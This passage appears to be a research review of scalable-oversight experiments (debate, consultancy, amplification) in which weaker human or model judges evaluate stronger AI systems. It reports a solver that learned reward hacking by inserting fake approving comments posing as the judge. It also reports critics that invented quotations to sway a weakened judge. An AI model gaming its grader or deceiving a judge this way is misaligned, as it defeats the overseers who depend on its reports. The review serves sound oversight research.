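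Zhang and colleagues have not measured c for people. In one of their simulations, a smaller model questioned a larger one about very difficult exam questions. It accepted 32 per cent of the larger model's false first answers unchanged, but only 25 per cent of the correct ones. They suggest the smaller model may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims.

### Ten papers with one assumption

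The pharmacist's questions at least have clear answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much we can learn from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model about whether a new AI system is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions leaves humans to answer questions like this one, on which experts may disagree. The breakdown still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

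Training on human approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, so the system learns to avoid those and is left with the ones reviewers tend to miss.

The overall conclusion can be wrong even if every leaf judgment is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the only risk is that this theory is wrong, the probability is one in ten. A person who assesses one paper can correctly answer "10 per cent" in either case.

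In amplification, somebody higher in the tree must think to ask what the papers have in common. In debate, an opponent who knows about the shared theory can point it out, and in prover-estimator debate Bob can build the dependence into his probabilities. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols don't handle such correlations satisfactorily. A group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated, and copies of one AI system may all overlook this. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the AI's choice of papers.

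The calculation for the ten medicines also treated every error as independent. Suppose 15 of the 45 safe pairs are safe only because the patient's kidneys work well, and the pharmacist judges all 15 from a single reading of the laboratory report. That leaves 31 separate chances of a mistake instead of 45, and the probability of at least one false alarm falls from 36 to 27 per cent. But if the pharmacist misreads that report, all 15 pairs look dangerous, and anyone who counts them as 15 independent warnings will be far too confident that the danger is real.

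## What have experiments shown about judges who lack facts?

An experiment on debate needs debaters with some advantage over the judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave their debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for better reasoning, and many later researchers did the same. Others used judges with no expertise in the subject, or showed the judge the whole problem and relied on the debaters to be better at solving it. Debate looks far more useful in some of these experiments than in others, partly because the judges' disadvantages differed.

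In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent with six random pixels to 88.9 per cent in debates, but the task also became easier. With random pixels, the judge chose among all ten digits. In the debates, the liar had to name one false digit at the start, and the judge chose only between the two digits that the debaters had named. Irving and colleagues also ran debates without this commitment, in which the judge chose among all ten digits and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy was then 74.4 per cent, so about half of the gain came from an honest debater helping to choose the pixels, and the rest from making the liar commit to one false digit. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2 per cent with random pixels, 59.7 per cent in debates without the commitment and 85.2 per cent in debates with it, so most of the gain came from the commitment.

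### What a hidden source tests

Most later experiments hid a story from the judge instead of a picture. They used the harder questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Annotators with unlimited reading time answered these correctly, but most annotators with only 45 seconds got them wrong. In a debate, the judge sees the question and two possible answers but not the story. The judge would probably answer correctly if given the story and plenty of time, so the judge lacks facts rather than the ability to reason about them.

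The debaters can reveal these facts by quoting the story, and the software marks quotations that match the text exactly, so nobody can pass off invented quotations as genuine. The judge also understands ordinary English, and each debater has a well-informed opponent who can catch false statements. These conditions are about as favorable as they could be for a judge who lacks facts. Success here is therefore no evidence that debate works when neither debater can show the judge the missing fact, as with the unseen coin.

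Experiments that hide a story from the judge give only indirect evidence about judges with limited reasoning. The story is too long to fit into the debate, so the debaters have to pick out the passages that matter, as they would for a judge who had the text but no time to read it. But most judges can see what the right sentence implies once they are shown it, whereas someone checking a long proof may have every line in view and still not see which one fails. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls hidden information a poor proxy for superior ability, because even a judge who knows the subject can fall for a lie too sophisticated to reason through.

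### Judges who couldn't read the story

The first debate experiments on QuALITY, by Parrish and others in 2022, tested debates of one and two turns. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates didn't make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that debate loses some of its advantage when the judge can see the passage. If so, part of the benefit in later studies came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge evaluate it.

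*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports an experiment in which judges could not read any of the story themselves. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The science-fiction stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation verified against the story. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

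Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story. On average, a debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the text and a consultancy 5.8 per cent. The researchers argue that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story can't refute it, so debaters don't need a quotation for everything. Consultants had no opponent, so judges had to extract the evidence themselves. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key passage from a dishonest consultant.

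The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater didn't make good use of important evidence in the story. In 38 per cent, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 29 per cent, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. (These categories overlap.) The judges also ended a third of these debates too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters couldn't respond to their latest reasoning. More access to the story wouldn't have fixed most of these problems.

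When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Certified quotations help the judge only if the debater finds the right ones. GPT-4 was also less persuasive than people when defending a wrong answer. Judges chose the wrong answer in 13 per cent of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended it, compared with 40 per cent where a human did.

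Experiments with stronger models soon gave a different result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and a second model select the most persuasive. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges, kept 21 after a test phase, and collected over a thousand hours of judging. They also used language models as judges.

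| Who judged | No help | One adviser | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89 per cent comes from an earlier group of annotators, and Khan and colleagues expect it to be a low estimate for their questions. Even so, people who read a short debate did almost as well as people who could read the whole story. The model judges closed about 60 per cent of the gap between having no help and having the text. The researchers showed these judges each debate twice, with the debaters in a different order, to cancel out a bias towards one position.

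Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. The honest debater probably gains more from extra skill because more genuine passages in the story support the true answer than the false one. This advantage may not carry over to questions where the debaters have no verified text to quote. Khan and colleagues note that access to information is only one way future models may be ahead of their supervisors.

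### Judges who weren't experts

For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words, and neither was given a hidden text. The judges were people recruited online, who chose the statement they thought correct before and after reading the debate.

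Accuracy in the basic debate condition rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It started below 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, because participants held false beliefs. If the debate had only made them doubt those beliefs and guess instead, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent. Slightly more than half of the improvement could therefore have happened without anyone learning which statement was true.

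Results from other groups in the study give some reason to think that people did learn something. Among participants who would later discuss the question with others, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read a debate, although this gain wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Among those who would later discuss the question with two language models, accuracy rose only from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

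People who learn the general fact behind a debate should also do better on related questions, so the researchers asked one group about a different statement on the same topic. After reading, 58.4 per cent were right, almost the same as in the basic condition, but the group was too small to rule out guessing.

One likely reason debate helped, even though the debaters had no certified evidence, is that the rules made lying difficult. Each debater had to keep to a general position on the topic, and the general position behind a false statement was also false. For example, a debater who claimed that American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. That conflicts with many other things a reader might half remember, such as Concorde. A small lie unconnected to anything else would be a harder test, and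 closer to the unseen coin.

The language models that judged the same debates had mixed results. These are the figures for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
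| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models generally don't. Unlike the people, however, most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had few facts to learn from a debate and many chances to be misled. Gemma, a small model with the most to learn from a better-informed debater, ended up slightly worse than guessing.

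To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the models what to believe, and half of these instructions were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, while three other commercial models changed very little. At most, the instructions misinformed these judges, without removing facts the models had learned in training.

### What the humans already knew

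People who work with an AI system can outperform it without being able to evaluate its arguments. In 2022, Bowman and others found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and from QuALITY. The experimenters suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

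Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. This pattern fits a much simpler strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. It doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they may also have talked longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no significant difference. Prior knowledge couldn't have helped much there, because the stories were fictional and participants had only five minutes.

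Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time, both overall and on the questions the person can't answer. If the person uses their own answers where they know them and the model's answers elsewhere, they are right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent of the time, five points better than the model. If the model improves to 99 per cent, this strategy gives 99.2 per cent. In both cases, the person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could already answer, and has no way to detect the rest.

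In the first of their two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75 per cent of the time by itself. People who only talked to the model were right 69 per cent of the time. Others also read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer, and were right 73 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

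The second experiment gave people more opportunity to look up what they didn't know. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their final accuracy was 74 per cent. Another group, which also received the model's suggestions about what to investigate, reached 73 per cent. Both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

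Many of the facts were presumably on the internet, but the participants often didn't know which ones to look for. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Several participants took the absence of a clear contradiction as confirmation. Their research helped somewhat, since they moved less strongly towards the model's answers when those answers were wrong. But being able to look facts up is much less helpful without somebody to point out which fact matters. A good opponent in a debate has a reason to do that, but these participants had no such opponent.

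### Judges who saw the whole problem

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One model proposed an answer to a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. This requires no outside facts, so a judge who gets a puzzle wrong has reasoned badly.

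The researchers compared this form of debate with having the first model argue for its answer unopposed. They scored judges from 0 to 100 by averaging how well the judges recognised correct answers and how well they recognised incorrect ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
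| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

(With a simpler prompt, the third pair gained 7.3 points.) A bigger difference in problem-solving ability didn't guarantee a benefit. The last pair differed by 13 percentage points and gained nothing, while the third pair differed by less than nine and did gain. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

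When debate worked, the critic typically gave the judge something to test, such as an input that made a program fail. Such an input is a witness, because the judge can run through the program with it and see the wrong result. Judges in the three successful pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

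In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked less once a critic had joined in. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, although they had everything they needed to test it. A judge can therefore rely on trust even when a claim can be checked. A short, easily tested objection does little to help a judge who has enough facts but limited reasoning unless the judge is in the habit of testing objections.

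### Training debaters on mathematics

These experiments used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker one. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human who scores the answers. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

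The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. In the debate version, another copy of the larger model criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

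Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to add confident comments, written as if by the judge or a critic, saying that its solution was correct. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

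Under the judge's instructions, a solution may use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on a more advanced result, such as a theorem from a research paper or the published solution to a competition problem, without including a complete proof. The judge decides what counts as advanced. The judge is also warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist. Nobody can use a calculator, a search engine or code.

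Under this rule, a judge who meets an unfamiliar theorem at a leaf doesn't need to find out whether it is true, and can reject any solution that cites it without proof. Some correct answers lose as a result. In mathematics, a solver can avoid this by proving the theorem from facts the judge accepts, if the proof is short enough. But a doctor can't prove a patient's potassium level from an undergraduate textbook, so an equivalent rule for medicine would have to specify which sources the judge should believe.

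Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge with weaker reasoning. It saw the same problems and solutions, but they switched off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge much sooner than the normal judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. The reply had made no difference in earlier tests with the normal judge. This is the clearest evidence from these studies that more debate can make up for weaker reasoning when the judge's information stays the same.

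In the debates that produced this result, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. The weakened judge was easily swayed, although it had the full solution in front of it. In the experiments with hidden stories, software would not have certified such quotations. Even with the normal judge, early versions of the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

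Their scoring rule also made the judge's task harder. The verdict depended on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a judge who found a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the answer was right. That can mean solving the whole problem, which debate is meant to spare the judge.

### Letting the experts settle it

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier by having the expert models cooperate. Two models that disagreed looked for the *crux*, the premise, step or subquestion that caused their disagreement. After discussing it, each kept its answer or adopted the other's. They repeated this for up to five turns, and then a weaker model gave a verdict. In ordinary debate, both models had to defend their original answers throughout.

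The study, published in July 2026, used 620 very difficult questions from three collections that cover graduate-level science, law, medicine and many other subjects. On each question, exactly one of the two models had initially been right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw the full questions but probably lacked both knowledge and reasoning ability. They were right 19.6 per cent of the time without help, 49.2 per cent after a debate, 57.0 per cent after the two models presented their cases independently, and 62.1 per cent after the models discussed the crux.

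On average, the debates gave these judges no useful guidance about which of the two original answers to choose, since tossing a coin would have been right half the time. The cooperative method did better, but the judges seldom had to check a crux because the two expert models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607 and had to choose between competing answers only 12 times. The gain came mainly from the experts correcting each other. A judge who always accepted the first answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, but wouldn't normally know which model was better.

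The judge also learns less from agreement reached this way than from a concession in debate, because these models were supposed to agree if they could. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and acknowledge that the models can converge on a wrong answer. Only weak judges benefited. With the two stronger judges they tested, ordinary debate was about three percentage points better.

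### Comparisons still to make

None of these experiments varied the judge's facts and reasoning independently on the same questions. Khan and colleagues varied only the facts, by comparing judges who could and couldn't read a story, while Kenton and colleagues compared a judge with a version of itself that could reason less. The QuALITY questions would suit an experiment that varied both. Half of the judges would have the story, and half would see only the quotations that others showed them. Within each half, some judges would have a minute and others an hour. The hurried pharmacist corresponds to a judge with the story and one minute, and the logician to a judge with an hour and no story.

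Running this experiment with debate, amplification and market making would take twelve conditions. In the amplification version, each person would see only a small part of the task, as in Ought's film review experiment, but would also have to choose the subquestions. The market-making version would need people to report their final beliefs, unlike the large 2025 experiment, which had no human participants.

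The three studies in which the judge saw the whole problem also used only language models as judges. Human judges took part in the experiments where the judge lacked a text or expertise. So the evidence that debate helps weaker reasoners comes from models. The best evidence that it helps people comes from cases where a debater could show them the missing sentence.

The single adviser normally used for comparison is also too easy to beat. In most of these studies, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepted everything it said would be right only 50 per cent of the time. A real AI system that is usually right would be much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people overseeing a leading model did better with an oversight protocol than when they heard the model argue for the answer it had chosen. The October 2026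 study doesn't fill this gap, because researchers also assigned the statements its adviser defended.

Finally, most experiments record only whether the verdict was right. A judge who knows nothing about surgery may reject a faulty treatment plan because of a mistaken objection, and the experimenters will count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a stricter test, with long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts have marked where the error is or explained it. One set of examples contains arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about what its errors are. An experimenter could use these to test whether a judge understood the decisive fact or only picked the right side.
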